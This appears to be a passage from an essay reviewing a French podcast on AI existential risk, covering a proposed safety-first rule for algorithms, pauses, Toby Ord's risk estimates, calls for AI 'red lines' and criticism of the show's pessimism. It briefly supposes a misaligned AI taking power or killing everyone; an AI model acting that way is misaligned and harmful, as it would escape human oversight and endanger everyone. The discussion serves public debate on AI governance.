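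In the longest chapter, which lasts almost 21 minutes, Hoang discusses what he calls the "presumption of non-conformity". A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, without regulators having to prove harm, and Hoang wants a similar rule for algorithms. He and Thürler then spend only four minutes on a pause, which is a closely related idea. A pause stops everyone until some agreed condition is met, while the presumption stops each developer until that developer has produced evidence of safety. The presumption would cover YouTube's recommendations as well as a superintelligence, so people who disagree about which is more urgent could both support it. But the presumption depends on somebody knowing how to test for safety, and the tests for the most advanced systems are still poor.

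### Other ways the world could end

In all these interviews, existential risk comes up as a danger from AI. None of the headings mentions asteroids, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Other French introductions to the subject are broader. In the university lesson *Anthropocène et risque existentiel*, Vanderlinden asks students to imagine a meteorite destroying the Earth, and then a misaligned AI taking power. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) starts from AI but includes biological weapons and nuclear war as dangers AI might make more likely. It suggests that the most credible danger may be what AI does to societies through unemployment, disinformation and division, a list close to the subjects of the Pause IA interview.

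A podcast about AI can reasonably concentrate on AI, and Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) support that choice. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one philosopher's judgements, which nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. But if they are roughly right, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

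The narrow focus leaves out some useful comparisons. Governments have decades of experience with nuclear inspections, including failures, and anyone proposing to inspect data centres could learn from it. The risks also differ ethically, because an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, while an AI that did so might build one. What that civilisation contained would matter a great deal to anyone worried about suffering.

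Thürler's known work from 2025 is all about AI. On 30 April he was the guest on episode 12 of the French podcast *Esprit IA*, titled "L'IA est un risque mortel pour l'humanité" (AI is a mortal risk to humanity). The title may be the host's wording, but it fits Thürler's essay. Episode 10 had covered the opposing view, that of "the techno-optimists".

Thürler also interviewed Charbel-Raphaël Segerie about the risks of AI. The interview was out by December 2025, when Rephonic showed a link to it in another episode's notes. Segerie runs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, and previously led EffiSciences' work on AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that researchers were putting too much effort into trying to understand the inner workings of AI models and too little into other ways of making them safe. His centre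 later helped to organise a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. The call is much more about governance than alignment, and it is a smaller demand than a pause in AI development.

No episode from 2025 or 2026 is confirmed to be mainly about pandemics, nuclear war, the collapse of civilisation, human enhancement or the far future, but Thürler has released so many since mid-2025 that some could easily be. The newest episode listed in December 2025 promoted the YouTube channel and new book of Le Précepteur, a popular French philosophy teacher, so Thürler had not limited himself to engineers and campaigners.

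### The complaint about pessimism

One hostile review on Rephonic says the guests oppose AI and accuses the podcast of "néoluddisme", of presenting only the case against AI, and of being ideological instead of scientific. Another finds the podcast depressing and its tone soporific. Around 2021, long before the interviews discussed here, an admirer praised the views expressed on the podcast as factual, precise and sourced.

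In the question-and-answer episode, someone tells Thürler that his channel focuses too much on the dangers of AI and too little on its potential. He replies for nearly two and a half minutes, but the chapter list does not include what he said. The comparison with civil engineers in his essay would be one answer.

The comparison with an engineer inspecting a bridge answers the charge of hating technology. It answers the charge of one-sidedness less well, because the engineer also knows how many people need to cross the bridge. The guest list is a little more varied than the reviewer acknowledges. It includes the entrepreneur who discussed the future of the web and was building an AI audio app. Thürler asked him whether people should welcome what was coming, and asked Hoang whether recommendation algorithms could be beneficial. Still, the three interviews that cover AI risk most fully have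 no surviving chapter on what people would lose if AI came later.

Judging a pause in AI development means weighing that loss against the reduction in extinction risk, which a listener who has heard only about the dangers can't do. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million deaths that could have been prevented. If the same delay lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, it would save 8 million of the people now alive, in expectation. The tenth and the 1 in 1,000 are invented as well, and halving or doubling either could reverse the result.
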